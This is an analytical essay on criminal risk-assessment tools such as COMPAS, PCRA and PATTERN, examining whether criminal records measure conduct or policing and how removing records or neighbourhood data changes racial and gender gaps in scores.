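Suppose the harm of a crime is 100, the direct cost of detention is 20, and the wider cost is 10 for a Black defendant and 2 for a white one. The benefit of detention then exceeds its costs above a risk of 30 per cent for the Black defendant and 22 per cent for the white one. If the crime is ten times as harmful, the thresholds fall to 3 and 2.2 per cent. Huq would use a single threshold for serious crimes, arguing that the wider costs are tiny compared with the harm of a murder or a rape. The gap here shrinks from 8 percentage points to 0.8, but the Black defendant's threshold is still more than a third higher. Huq's single threshold is therefore a simplification that the test doesn't strictly support.

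The test gives no special weight to false positives, the issue ProPublica raised about COMPAS, because a child whose father goes to prison loses him whether or not he would have reoffended. Kasy (2024) also argues, in *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality*, that most definitions of algorithmic fairness reflect the interests of decision-makers, such as profit, rather than those of disadvantaged groups.

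Applying Huq's test would be hard. Existing tools don't measure the harms of detention, and Huq calls measuring the wider ones a massive task. US courts would also apply strict scrutiny to racial thresholds, and such a rule might well fail it. A racial average is also a poor guide to an individual's circumstances. A white father in a poor town may have children who depend on him as much as a Black father's children do, and a Black defendant may have no dependants. Huq suggests that a court could sometimes use socioeconomic differences instead of race, which would come closer to the reason for the higher threshold.

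Mayson thinks the two proposals may be compatible, because hers concerns how to measure risk and Huq's concerns how to distribute coercion. A tool could give accurate scores and still fail Huq's test if judges used them to lock up too many people. The same scores could pass if they led to help that people wanted.

### What judges do with scores

All these proposals assume that judges' responses to scores can be changed. The evidence so far suggests that scores have little effect. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that in the first randomised field trial, which covered 1,891 cases, judges who saw the PSA's recommendations followed them about 70 per cent of the time. But these judges made about as many errors in predicting reoffending as judges who didn't see the recommendations, and this held across race and gender. A 2019 analysis of 22 non-randomised studies found small falls in imprisonment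 and reoffending after courts adopted risk tools, but more than half the studies had a serious risk of bias.

Virginia's experience is more relevant to sentencing. Legislators there introduced risk scores mainly to keep low-risk people out of prison. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, a 2026 study of college admissions, reports that the economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that low scores led to shorter sentences but high scores led to longer ones. The longer sentences are the off-label effect that Collins feared. Judges were also lenient with young defendants despite their high scores, and used the scores less over time.

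Judges also departed from the scores in ways linked to race. In Virginia, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, these departures tended to result in longer sentences for Black defendants. Mayson reports that in Kentucky, judges in rural and mostly white counties responded to bail scores differently than judges in cities with more Black residents did, and white defendants benefited more. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite the Virginia study to point out that a less biased score does not necessarily lead to less biased decisions.

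In a study of 62 bail judges by Angelova and colleagues, a minority did better than the algorithm when they overruled it, apparently because they used relevant details it lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicted little. Forcing every judge to follow the algorithm's score would prevent both the good and the bad overrides.

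This evidence supports Mayson's emphasis on how courts respond to a score, but it also shows that relabelling the score won't be enough. A judge who receives a score meant to guide treatment can still use it to lengthen a sentence. A court could prevent that by fixing the sentence's length before anyone calculates the score, or by sending the score only to the officials who arrange help.

### Punishment still needs a reason

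For bail and supervision, changing what a score leads to answers much of the objection to using criminal records. If two convictions lead to an offer of housing, it matters less whether poverty or heavy policing contributed to them. It still matters somewhat, because help is limited. A homeless man with no convictions may need the flat just as much, and a programme that selects people by their records would pass him over.

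Whether Mayson's argument applies to punishment depends on why the court counts the record. In the fraud case, the first man's record adds 18 months to his minimum. If the court adds them because he is likely to offend again, her argument applies, and the court should ask whether treatment or a job would reduce the danger with less harm. It doesn't apply if the court adds them because he is more to blame than a first offender, since she accepts that blame can justify punishment. The federal guidelines would add those months even without a risk score. Anyone who objects to the extra months has to return to the earlier arguments about whether repetition increases blame and whether injustice helped produce the record.

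Mayson's exception for acute threats raises the same problem. Officials would have to decide who is too dangerous for support alone, and they would probably look first at past violence. The people they detained would bear the heaviest burden because of their records, so the court would need to show that those records were a fair reason to detain them.

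## Whether records measure conduct or law enforcement

An offence reaches someone's criminal record only if a victim reports it or police discover it, police arrest that person, and a prosecutor wins a conviction. Many offences go unrecorded. If this happens equally often in every group, the record is a rough measure of conduct, but if it depends on race, gender or income, the record also measures how police and courts enforced the law.

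### Violence

Robbery victims can often describe the robber, so researchers can compare arrests with a source other than the police. Every year the US government surveys households about crimes they suffered, including those they didn't report to the police. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (2025) charts the rate of violent victimization since 1993 alongside the portion reported to the police.

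*Race and Ethnicity of Violent Crime Offenders and Arrestees, 2018* (Beck, 2021) compared one year of the survey with FBI arrest figures for rape, robbery and assault.

| | Share of US population | Offenders described by victims | Offenders in incidents reported to police | People arrested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60% | 52% | 48% | 46% |
| Black | 13% | 29% | 35% | 33% |
| Hispanic | 18% | 14% | 13% | 18% |

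Black people's share of arrests was well above their share of the population, but close to their share of the offenders victims described. White people's share of arrests was significantly lower than their share of all offenders described, but not significantly lower than their share of those described in incidents reported to police. Some of the racial difference in arrests may therefore arise when victims decide whether to call the police, before an officer makes any choice.

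Arrests match reported offending less closely for Hispanic people, who accounted for 21 per cent of arrests for the more serious violent crimes but 12 per cent of offenders in reported incidents. Some of that gap may exist because some victims couldn't tell that their attacker was Hispanic.

The survey also has weaknesses. Victims gave no race or ethnicity for the offender in 14 per cent of incidents, and some victims of domestic violence won't tell an interviewer about it. Lohr (2025), in *Interpreting the 2024 National Violent Crime Statistics*, notes that only about 40 per cent of 18- to 24-year-olds, usually the age group that suffers the most crime, responded in 2024.

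Even so, the survey counts against a claim by Cofone and Khern-am-nuai. They know of no evidence that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate than others, and they argue that reliable figures exist only for arrests. Victims' descriptions are evidence of such a difference in violent crime, though they don't explain it, and poverty and segregation may account for much of it. The survey can't show whether there is a difference in crimes without a victim.

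### The same assault in Memphis and Nashville

National shares can match even if arrests are a poor guide to what any one person did. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) covers nearly 3.5 million violent incidents that police in sixteen states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, each of whom was Black or white. The table shows how often police made an arrest.

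| Offence | White offender | Black offender |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

For every offence, arrest rates are lower for Black offenders than for white offenders. They should be higher if heavier enforcement had inflated Black offenders' records for violence. Much of the difference depends on where people live. In Memphis, 89 per cent of the people who committed simple assaults were Black, and police made an arrest in 26 per cent of cases. In and around Nashville, 57 per cent were Black, and police made an arrest in 54 per cent of cases. Within each city, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. Someone who committed four simple assaults could expect about one arrest in Memphis and two in Nashville, so a court that counted arrests would think the Nashville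 offender was twice as violent.

Fogliato and colleagues suggest two explanations for the low arrest rates. Police may put less effort into solving crimes against Black victims, which would mean fewer arrests of Black offenders because most violence happens between people of the same race. Or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. If the first explanation is right, the low arrest rates are themselves an injustice, mainly to the victims.

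Fogliato and colleagues cite research by Lantz and Wenger that found the opposite pattern in crimes that Black and white people committed together. The place, victim and witnesses were the same, but police were slightly more likely to arrest the Black offender. Black offenders may therefore escape arrest more often than white offenders because of where they live, but less often than white accomplices in the same crime.

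These figures cover only crimes that police knew about. Some agencies may not have submitted incidents that they never solved, and some of the arrests may have been mistaken. Fogliato and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of race with a regression, but the size and even the direction of the estimate changed with the sample, so they draw no conclusion about the causal effect of race.

### Drugs and speeding

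Someone who buys drugs doesn't call the police about the sale, as a theft victim might about a theft, so drug arrests depend much more on where officers look. National surveys have found that Black and white Americans use drugs at similar rates, yet police arrest Black people for drug offences at a far higher rate.

*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) describes two studies that measured conduct without relying on arrests. In Seattle, Beckett and colleagues used surveys and street observation to estimate who delivered drugs. Because police concentrated on certain areas, they arrested a larger share of the Black people who delivered drugs than of the white people who did. Cai and colleagues measured speeding from the movement of mobile phones and found that some neighbourhoods got more tickets than others for the same amount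 of speeding.

So the direction of the error depends on the offence. Discounting every long record in group A, like the 4-month discount in the enforcement example, would reduce an error in drug records but could increase one in records of violence. The evidence fits better with ignoring convictions for drug possession in both groups.

### Bail, fines and guilty pleas

After an arrest, a prosecutor decides whether to bring charges and which ones. Skeem and Lowenkamp list these decisions and mandatory minimum sentences among the factors besides conduct that shape a criminal record. They also say that researchers disagree about how much of the racial difference comes from conduct and how much from officials' decisions, and that the answer varies with the crime and the stage of the case.

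Most convictions come from guilty pleas. Laufer's undergraduate thesis, *Compounding Injustice* (2019), examined people convicted by a Philadelphia court in 2011 and found that about 83 per cent had pleaded guilty.

Income can affect a person's criminal record because a defendant who can't afford bail waits in jail, and pleading guilty may be the quickest way out. Laufer (2020), in *Feedback Effects in Repeat-Use Criminal Risk Assessments*, cites a study of Philadelphia by the economist Will Dobbie and colleagues, who found that pretrial detention significantly increases convictions, mainly because more defendants plead guilty. The study compared defendants who were assigned, more or less by chance, to stricter or more lenient bail judges. Comparing detained and released defendants directly would be misleading because judges detain people in more serious cases. Detention had no net effect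 on later crime, but it made people less likely to hold a formal job.

Suppose police arrest 100 people who can pay bail and 100 who can't, on equally strong evidence. If courts convict 50 of the first group and 60 of the second, ten people in the second group have convictions because they lacked money. Those ten may still be guilty, since some guilty people in the first group may have escaped conviction because they could wait for a trial. Either way, the two groups' records differ although their conduct didn't, and a later judge can't tell which ten convictions to discount.

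Unpaid fines can also worsen a record. If a court makes payment a condition of probation, not paying violates probation. The US Supreme Court held in *Bearden v. Georgia* (1983) that a judge must ask why the person didn't pay before jailing them, so the outcome depends on how carefully the judge examines the reason. If the judge orders 60 days in jail, the old conviction rises from one point to two under the federal guidelines. A richer person with the same conviction can afford the fine and stays at one point.

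Differences in records by income are harder to check against conduct than differences by race, because victims can describe an attacker's appearance but not his income. Laufer calculated scores on the PSA, a bail risk tool, for Philadelphia defendants and mapped them by zip code. Scores for the risk of a new arrest tended to be highest in areas where police had made many arrests in the past, which also tended to be poorer and to have more Black residents. Heavier policing could produce that pattern, but so could more crime in poor areas.

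### Men and women

Men made up 89 per cent of the people in Laufer's sentencing data. For violence, much of the difference between men's and women's records must come from conduct, because victims mostly describe male attackers. It is less clear how much leniency towards women adds to that difference, especially for minor offences. If an officer arrests a man for shoving someone in a bar but sends a woman home with a warning for the same act, only the man gets a record.

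Laufer compared men and women with similar risk scores, prior records and charges. Counting up to two years after release, the men's new sentences totaled an average of 46 days more than the women's. This could be because the men committed more or worse crimes, or because police and courts responded more harshly to the same ones. Among people convicted only of dealing drugs, the estimated difference was 65 days, but it was too imprecise to rule out zero.

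If women get more leniency, a woman with three convictions has probably offended more often than a man with three. Courts that count their records equally would then repeat the leniency, and the man could complain, like someone from a heavily patrolled street, that his record makes him look worse than others who offended as often.

### How a risk tool can predict patrols

Errors in criminal records also cause a problem when researchers check a risk tool against new arrests. Label bias arises when a tool is trained to predict a measurable stand-in, such as arrest, that differs systematically from the outcome people care about, such as crime.

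In an earlier example, an instrument rated people with long records as high risk, and 60 per cent of them reoffended, compared with 30 per cent of everyone else. Suppose that "reoffended" meant "arrested again", that all 2,000 people use cannabis equally often, and that the people with long records have them only because they live on heavily patrolled streets.

| | Long record, heavily patrolled street | Short record, quiet street |
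|---|---|---|
| People in group A | 600 | 400 |
| People in group B | 300 | 700 |
| Use cannabis again | 100% | 100% |
| Arrested again | 60% | 30% |

In this example, everyone behaves the same way, and the instrument's ratings reflect only where the police are. A researcher who compared the ratings with new arrests would still find them perfectly calibrated in both groups, because the patrols that produced the old arrests also produce the new ones. To find the mistake, the researcher would need a measure of conduct from outside the police, such as an anonymous survey, because more arrest data would have the same flaw.

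### How far the defence of arrests reaches

Skeem and Lowenkamp anticipate this objection in their study of the PCRA, a tool that federal probation officers use to plan supervision. They focus on new arrests for violence, which they call the least biased outcome available. Police have less discretion over arrests for violent crime than over arrests for drug use or public-order offences.

They give three reasons to trust such arrests. First, victims' descriptions show about the same racial differences as arrests do. They cite a finding that about 60 per cent of robbery victims describe a Black attacker. Beck's figure of 51 per cent of robbery offenders in 2018 is lower but still about four times the Black share of the population. Second, people's reports of their own offending show similar racial differences, particularly for serious and violent crime. Third, when someone's drug use, employment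 or other changeable risk factors on the PCRA change, the chance of a new arrest changes too. This third reason is weaker evidence, because someone who loses a job may also spend more time where police can see him.

The first two reasons support using violent arrests to compare racial groups across the country. But they don't show that such arrests measure each person's conduct equally well, as Memphis and Nashville illustrate. Fogliato and colleagues also warn that a tool trained on arrests will badly underestimate the danger from people whose crimes rarely lead to arrest, such as sex offenders.

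A risk tool can have biased inputs even when the outcome it predicts is measured well. The PCRA counts all prior arrests, including drug arrests. If drug enforcement had greatly inflated Black offenders' scores, they should have had fewer violent arrests than white offenders with the same score. Skeem and Lowenkamp found that they had slightly more, which is a good answer to the concern for this tool. Marquette Law School's *Race and Risk Assessment* (2017) raises a remaining doubt, that a long record can make someone a "usual suspect" whom police are more likely to arrest by mistake.

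The defence doesn't extend to tools that predict arrest for any offence. In Skeem and Lowenkamp's sample, police arrested 27 per cent of people again, but only 7 per cent for violence, so about three-quarters of those rearrested had no new arrest for a violent crime. A tool that predicts all of these arrests relies heavily on offences where, as Skeem and Lowenkamp concede, police have more discretion.

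### When more information makes a prediction worse

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that telling a risk tool where someone lives can increase the effect of heavy policing on its predictions instead of correcting for it. Suppose two men each had two drug arrests in the past year. Police catch one offence in two on the first man's street and one in four on the second man's, which implies about four offences by the first man and eight by the second. People who offend unusually often or rarely in one year tend to be closer to average the next, so suppose each man moves halfway towards an average of six offences. The first would then commit five offences and the second seven, leading to an expected 2.5 and 1.75 arrests. A tool that predicts arrests from criminal records alone would give the men the same score, but one that also used their addresses would rate the first man as higher risk, even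 though he is expected to offend less.

| | Heavily patrolled street | Quiet street |
|---|---|---|
| Past arrests | 2 | 2 |
| Past offences | 4 | 8 |
| Offences next year | 5 | 7 |
| Expected arrests next year | 2.5 | 1.75 |

A tool that uses only past arrests gives both men the same score. If it also uses their streets, it predicts arrests better but gives the higher score to the man who will commit fewer offences. A researcher could use the street to help estimate past offending, but a tool trained on arrests uses it to estimate future arrests.

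Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general condition for leaving a variable out. Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the measured one, Z the variable in question and X everything else the tool knows. If the prediction is linear in Z, leaving Z out makes the tool at least as accurate about Y whenever

sign of Cov(Y, Z | X) = −sign of Cov(Y′, Z | X)

Cov stands for covariance, which is positive when two things rise together and negative when one rises as the other falls. In the example, among people with equal arrest records, heavier patrols go with more future arrests but fewer future offences, so the two covariances have opposite signs and the tool should ignore the street.

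Researchers can calculate whether people from heavily policed areas are arrested more or less often than others with the same age and arrest record, but they have to assume whether those people offend more or less often. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used 25,918 real felony arrests from a large US county and simulated who would go on to offend. The model without location predicted better when they assumed that people from heavily policed areas offended less than comparable people elsewhere. The model with location predicted better when they assumed that people from those areas offended sufficiently more. If crime really is much more common in those areas, leaving location out would therefore be a mistake.

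They also tested the idea on health data, where the true outcome was easier to observe. Hospitals often choose patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs, although the aim is to find the sickest. A model using 128 facts about current health identified more high-need patients, and selected more Black patients, than a model using 150 facts that included past costs and demographic details. These gains in accuracy and equality depended on having a measure of sickness separate from spending, and criminal courts rarely have an equivalent measure of crime.

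### Whether COMPAS predicts more than youth

A tool might also do little more than identify young people. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) tests whether COMPAS scores predict a new arrest within two years better than they predict whether someone is under 25 or Black. The test turns each score into the best available estimate of each outcome, then compares the errors person by person.

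On a common measure of accuracy, COMPAS scores were almost as good at identifying people under 25 and Black defendants as at predicting who would be arrested again. Given one person who was arrested again and one who wasn't, COMPAS gave the first the higher score about 70 per cent of the time. The equivalent figures were 69 per cent for the person under 25 and 68 per cent for the Black defendant. Coston's test couldn't establish that COMPAS predicts arrest better than it predicts youth. The test also fell just short for race, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a required 0.025. A low p-value means that chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

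These results are inconclusive. The data gave too little evidence to rule out, by the test's standard, that COMPAS really measures age or race. Even a clear pass wouldn't have solved the cannabis problem, because a tool can predict arrests much better than it predicts race and still be predicting where police patrol. Coston also notes that the data leave out people who stayed in jail and had no opportunity to reoffend, although courts would use the tool on them too.

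### How punishment adds to the record

A prison sentence can also make later convictions more likely. Someone who loses his job and flat while in prison may be more likely to steal after his release. If he does, his next conviction accurately records what he did, but the earlier sentence may have helped cause the theft.

In the Philadelphia thesis, Laufer looked for this effect in 6,215 cases by comparing people who had similar prior records, current charges and estimated PSA scores but received different sentences. Each extra day of the original sentence was associated with 0.129 more days of new sentences up to two years after release, or about 47 days for each extra year. Among 1,473 people convicted only of dealing drugs, the increase was 0.094 days per extra day, or about 34 days per extra year.

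This isn't strong evidence that longer sentences cause more crime. Judges may have given longer sentences to people they had good reason to think would reoffend, for instance because of facts the court summaries leave out. The model also accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation in later sentences. Laufer cites a better-designed study of people convicted of felonies in Michigan, in which Harding and colleagues compared defendants who were assigned different judges by chance. A prison sentence raised the probability of later imprisonment by 18 to 19 per cent. Other research that Laufer reviews found little or no effect on crime. In one study, most of the later time in custody was for breaking conditions such as those of parole, so a person can return to prison more often without committing more crimes.

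Laufer's 2020 paper uses a simulation to show how such effects could accumulate. The process resembles drawing from an urn that starts with one blue ball and one red ball. A blue draw stands for a high-risk rating and a red draw for a low-risk one, and each ball drawn goes back with another of the same colour. The chance of a high-risk rating starts at one-half, then rises to two-thirds if the first rating is high-risk or falls to one-third if it is low-risk. As the urn fills up, each new ball changes the odds less, so early ratings have the greatest effect.

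A small bias grows in this model. Suppose that at each rating, officials rate one group high risk 5 percentage points more often than the urn alone would imply. By the tenth rating, people in that group are on average almost 13 points more likely to be rated high risk than people whom officials treat without bias. A typical validation study would not detect this growth, because it scores people once and follows them for a year or two.

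The simulation assumes that a high-risk rating makes the next one more likely, but real ratings persist less than it implies. Skeem and Lowenkamp report that 47 per cent of people whom the PCRA first rated high risk had moved to a lower category at their next assessment, about nine months later on average. Ratings can fall because the PCRA includes factors that can improve, such as employment and drug use. By contrast, most of the past events that the PSA counts stay in the score permanently. Under the federal sentencing rules, old sentences eventually stop counting, but each new conviction counts for years, and people on heavily patrolled streets are more likely to be convicted for the same conduct.

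## How much of the group difference runs through the record, and what leaving it out does

If one group has higher risk scores because its members have longer records, ignoring the record should narrow the gap in scores. The size of this effect depends on the share of the gap that comes from the record. Skeem and Lowenkamp measured that share among people under federal supervision, most of whom had been released from prison.

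### A gap of about one point

Between August 2010 and November 2013, federal probation officers scored 150,614 people on the PCRA, the tool they use to plan supervision. Skeem and Lowenkamp kept the 48,475 who were Black or non-Hispanic white, had complete scores and had at least a year of follow-up. The Black people in this pool were younger on average and more often male, and young men reoffend more whatever their race. The researchers therefore paired each Black person with a white person of the same age, sex and type of offence, which left 33,074 people. (The abstract gives 34,794. The same number appears in the abstract of a 2015 draft, so it is probably a leftover.)

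The PCRA has 15 items worth 18 points in total. Nine of those points come from a section called criminal history, which gives up to three for prior arrests, up to two for being young, and one each for past violence, varied offending, violations of supervision and trouble in custody. The other nine points cover work and schooling, social ties, drugs and alcohol, and motivation to change.

Black people scored 7.37 on average and white people 6.23, a gap of 1.14 points. The criminal history section accounted for 0.75 of a point, or 66 per cent, of that gap. The number of prior arrests, which require no proof of guilt, contributed most within that section.

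| Part of the PCRA | Points | Share of the racial gap | Racial difference, in standard deviations | Accuracy for violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal history | 9 | 66% | 0.34 | 73% |
| Employment and education | 3 | 28% | 0.33 | 62% |
| Social networks | 3 | 6% | 0.09 | 59% |
| Attitudes | 1 | 3% | 0.11 | 55% |
| Substance abuse | 2 | −3% | −0.06 | 57% |

The last column gives the chance that someone with a later violent arrest had scored higher than someone without one, so 50 per cent is no better than guessing. The whole tool reaches 74 per cent, one percentage point more than criminal history alone.

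The table gives little reason to expect that replacing the record with employment and education would help. Relative to the spread of scores, the racial difference on those items is almost as large as on criminal history, and they predict much less well. A tool that relied on drug problems and attitudes would nearly close the racial gap, but it would predict only slightly better than guessing.

Courts don't match defendants by age and offence. In the unmatched pool of 48,475 people, the gap was 1.86 points, and criminal history accounted for 73 per cent of it. Part of that larger share comes from the points given for youth.

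### Proxy or mediator

Skeem and Lowenkamp also tested Harcourt's claim that criminal history has become a proxy for race. They used definitions that Helena Kraemer and colleagues had published in 2001 for sorting out how risk factors work together. The test has three steps:

1. Establish which of the two factors comes first.
2. Check whether they correlate.
3. Compare how well each predicts the outcome alone and how well they predict it together.

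The record would be a proxy for race if adding it to race did not improve the prediction of later arrests. It is a mediator if race precedes the record, the two correlate, and the record predicts later arrests at least as well as race does.

Race precedes any criminal record, and its correlation with criminal history was 0.17. Criminal history had a correlation of 0.21 with later violent arrest, compared with only 0.05 for race. By these definitions, the record is a mediator between race and later violent arrest.

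The researchers then split the association between race and violent arrest into a part that ran through criminal history, estimated at 0.29, and a part that did not, estimated at 0.09. The first part is 76 per cent of the total of 0.38. The second was small but statistically significant, so they called the mediation partial. In the 2015 draft, Skeem and Lowenkamp had called it full and put criminal history's share of the score gap at 69 per cent.

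The criminal history scale includes points for youth, which complicates the result. Because the researchers matched the two groups on age, youth can't explain why Black people had higher criminal history scores. But young people reoffend more, so including age makes the scale a better predictor and helps "criminal history" outperform race. A scale of only past arrests, violations and misconduct might account for less than 76 per cent.

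The study also can't establish causes, as Skeem and Lowenkamp acknowledge. They say the results are what one would expect if race affected the record and the record affected later arrests. But one would also expect the same results if growing up in a poor, heavily patrolled district led to both early and later arrests.

Even a perfect result on this test would not settle whether the record is a fair basis for a decision. In the cannabis example, everyone used the drug equally often, and heavy patrols alone produced the long records. Police rearrested 48 per cent of group A and 39 per cent of group B, but people with the same record had the same rearrest rate in both groups. The record would pass as a complete mediator even though it measures only where the police are, and a record of serious violence could pass in the same way.

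Skeem and Lowenkamp have some evidence that the PCRA isn't like the cannabis example. They cite research in which similar tools predicted offences that people admitted to interviewers or that acquaintances reported, whether or not there was an arrest. This supports the claim that such scores track conduct, but it doesn't show whether courts should add time to a sentence for that conduct.

### The same record for a man and a woman

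A PCRA score meant roughly the same thing for Black and white people, but not for men and women. Skeem, John Monahan and Lowenkamp studied 14,310 federal offenders in *Gender, Risk Assessment, and Sanctioning* (2016). The PCRA doesn't use gender to calculate scores. According to Palo Alto University's summary of the study, *Gender Equality is an Inequality in Risk Assessment*, PCRA scores strongly predicted arrest for both sexes but overestimated women's likelihood of recidivism.

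This happens because most people in the data are men. Suppose 850 men and 150 women have the same score, and police later arrest 340 of the men (40 per cent) and 36 of the women (24 per cent). The rate for all 1,000 people is 37.6 per cent, which is slightly too low for the men but more than one and a half times the women's rate.

Removing the record would make this worse. Women had lower PCRA scores than men on average, and the whole difference came from men's longer criminal histories. Without the criminal history points, men and women would get about the same average score even though women reoffend less.

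Picard, Watkins and colleagues found a similar pattern in New York City in *Beyond the Algorithm*. They developed a research tool on people arrested in earlier years and applied it to more than 175,000 people arrested in 2015. Women had substantially lower rates of new arrest than men, even after the researchers controlled for criminal history. The tool adds two points for being male, which makes it more accurate and reduces its tendency to rate women as high risk. Pennsylvania's sentencing instrument adds one point for men, according to *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025). COMPAS uses separate models for men and women, as does PATTERN, the federal prison system's tool. PATTERN's high-risk category for general recidivism starts at 44 points for men and 50 for women, according to the Federal Bureau of Prisons' *Cut points used when calculating an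 inmates Risk of Recidivism*.

A tool that uses gender raises a man's score because of what other men do, and he can object to that. But a tool that ignores gender also generalises, since it estimates a woman's risk mainly from men's behaviour. A more serious doubt is that police may let women off more often for the same offences. If so, some of the difference in arrests reflects leniency, and tools that ignore gender overstate women's risk by less than the studies suggest.

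### Predicting without the record

Joan Petersilia and Susan Turner discussed the problem in *Guideline-Based Justice* (1987), a RAND Corporation report on what guidelines meant for racial minorities. Skeem and Lowenkamp cite the report when they call criminal history a conundrum, because it is among the best predictors of arrest and seems relevant to blame, but relying on it heavily adds more to racial disparities than relying on other good predictors does. They also cite the report to warn that removing suspect factors can make a tool less accurate, particularly when the tool has few items.

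Jabri (2019), in *Predictive Power at What Cost?*, measured both sides of this trade-off using data on 4,775 Black, white and Hispanic men whom officials in Broward County, Florida, had scored on COMPAS. Black men averaged 4.4 prior offences and white men 2.2. Jabri built a model to predict new arrests within two years, then removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much predictive power the model lost. Jabri separately estimated how much each factor contributed to the gap between Black and white men's COMPAS scores.

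| Information | Predictive power lost without it | Share of the Black–white score gap |
|---|---|---|
| Number of prior offences | 38–44% | about 29% |
| Neighbourhood | 0–3% | about 21% |

The 29 per cent follows from the paper's figures, though the paper doesn't state it. Each prior offence adds about 0.09 standard deviations to a score, and Black men had 2.14 more prior offences on average, which accounts for about 0.2 of the total gap of 0.69.

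Neighbourhood is therefore a much better candidate for removal than the record. It barely improves the prediction but accounts for a fifth of the racial gap. It also accounted for between 9 and 19 per cent of the score gap between men who qualified for a public defender, a rough sign of low income, and men who did not. Mayson objects that removing an input makes a tool worse at predicting arrests, which is a strong argument for keeping prior offences but hardly applies to addresses.

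Removing neighbourhood still led to more mistakes about some people. When Jabri subtracted its estimated influence from the scores and kept the number of high-risk ratings about the same, the share of correct predictions fell only from 62.8 to 62.5 per cent. Among men who were not arrested again, the share rated medium or high risk fell from 50.7 to 47.5 per cent for Black men and rose from 21.9 to 27.1 per cent for white men. The gap narrowed by 8.4 percentage points, more than half of it because more white men were wrongly rated medium or high risk.

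Jabri's results also suggest that dropping prior offences would reduce the gap by less than the full 29 per cent. In the model of COMPAS scores, leaving out prior offences raised the weight on the Black share of a neighbourhood's population from 0.12 to 0.30. Without the record, the model attributes part of its effect to other facts that correlate with race. These results depend on Jabri's reconstruction of COMPAS, whose formula is secret, and the reconstruction explains only about 55 per cent of the variation in scores.

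The New York study comes closer to directly testing a rule that leaves out the record. Picard and colleagues compared several hypothetical policies for detaining people before trial. One would detain everyone in the highest of their tool's five risk categories, which depend heavily on the record. Another would ignore the score and detain everyone charged with a violent felony or domestic violence. Each would detain just under a fifth of defendants.

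| | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Highest risk category** | | | |
| Detained, of all defendants | 22% | 16% | 10% |
| Detained, of those with no new arrest | 10% | 7% | 3% |
| **Current charge only** | | | |
| Detained, of all defendants | 21% | 19% | 15% |
| Detained, of those with no new arrest | 21% | 20% | 15% |

A rule that ignores the record and relies on the charge halves the gap in detention between Black and white defendants, from 12 percentage points to 6, but mainly by detaining more white people. It also doubles the share of Black defendants whom the court would detain although they had no later arrest. The charge was useless for predicting new arrests. The rule detained 21 per cent of Black defendants overall and 21 per cent of those with no new arrest, the same as if it had chosen them at random.

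That comparison favours the record in one respect. The outcome is any arrest within two years, so if police watch some streets more closely, a tool built from earlier arrests and convictions will predict new arrests well for that reason alone. A court that detains people charged with violence is also trying to prevent violence, and the charge may predict violence better than it predicts shoplifting.

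Picard and colleagues prefer a third policy, which would detain people only if they faced one of those charges and were also in the top two risk categories. They report that it would detain 13 per cent of both Black and white defendants and 14 per cent of Hispanic defendants, almost eliminating the disparity while still using the record. But their figures are hard to reconcile. They also report that the policy would detain 16 per cent of people with no new arrest, which is more than the 13 per cent it would detain overall. That would make it worse than choosing people at random, even though at least half the people in those two risk categories were arrested again.

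Designers can also keep the record but count it differently. Skeem and Lowenkamp compare the racial difference on several criminal history scales. It was 0.34 standard deviations on the PCRA and between 0.19 and 0.29 in the sentencing guidelines of four jurisdictions. It was 0.06 in a review of 21 studies that used a scale from research on psychopathy, and that scale still predicted recidivism well. The people in those studies may have differed from ordinary defendants, so a court can't assume it would get the same result. But the range suggests that what a scale counts, such as arrests or convictions, can matter as much as whether the record is used at all.

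A different approach leaves the inputs alone and limits the racial gap in the scores. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, who defend such limits, used causal methods to separate the racial bias in the COMPAS data from the bias that a model adds. They concluded that models like COMPAS make the bias in the data worse. They also concluded that race causes higher COMPAS scores, but the causal diagram that Rho and colleagues fitted to data from the same county had no path from race to the score.

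### What is left in the score

Removing the record also makes a tool rely more on its remaining inputs. The PSA, the bail tool, would have only a defendant's age and whether the current charge is violent.

Picard and colleagues published the weights of their New York tool, so we can calculate the effect of leaving out the record. A 45-year-old man gets four points for his age and two for being male. If he has three misdemeanour convictions and one missed court date from the past three years, has served a jail term and has another case open, he gets 17 more. His total of 23 puts him in the highest category. A 19-year-old man with no previous arrests gets 14 points for his age and two for being male, and his total of 16 puts him in the middle category. If the tool stopped counting the record, the older man would drop to six points and the lowest category, while the teenager would stay at 16.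 Designers could choose new weights, but only for age, sex and the current charge.

PATTERN has the same feature. The Federal Bureau of Prisons' *male pattern form* gives 40 points for the longest criminal history and 35 for being under 26. A man under 26 with no criminal history therefore starts in the medium-risk band, which runs from 31 to 43 points, before the prison counts schooling and other items. In January 2020, the US Justice Department stopped counting how young someone was when their record began and whether they had surrendered voluntarily to begin their sentence. These changes reduced the record's influence only slightly, because the criminal history score is still the largest item on the form.

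Being young can also keep a Pennsylvania defendant with no criminal record from getting a low-risk score. In *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions*, Lawless, Weng and colleagues (2025) examined the state's sentencing instrument with a method that searches every possible combination of answers instead of a sample of real defendants. They held age and sex fixed and let every fact about criminal history vary. They found two groups whose members could never get a low-risk score, each defined without reference to the record, including men aged 21 to 25.

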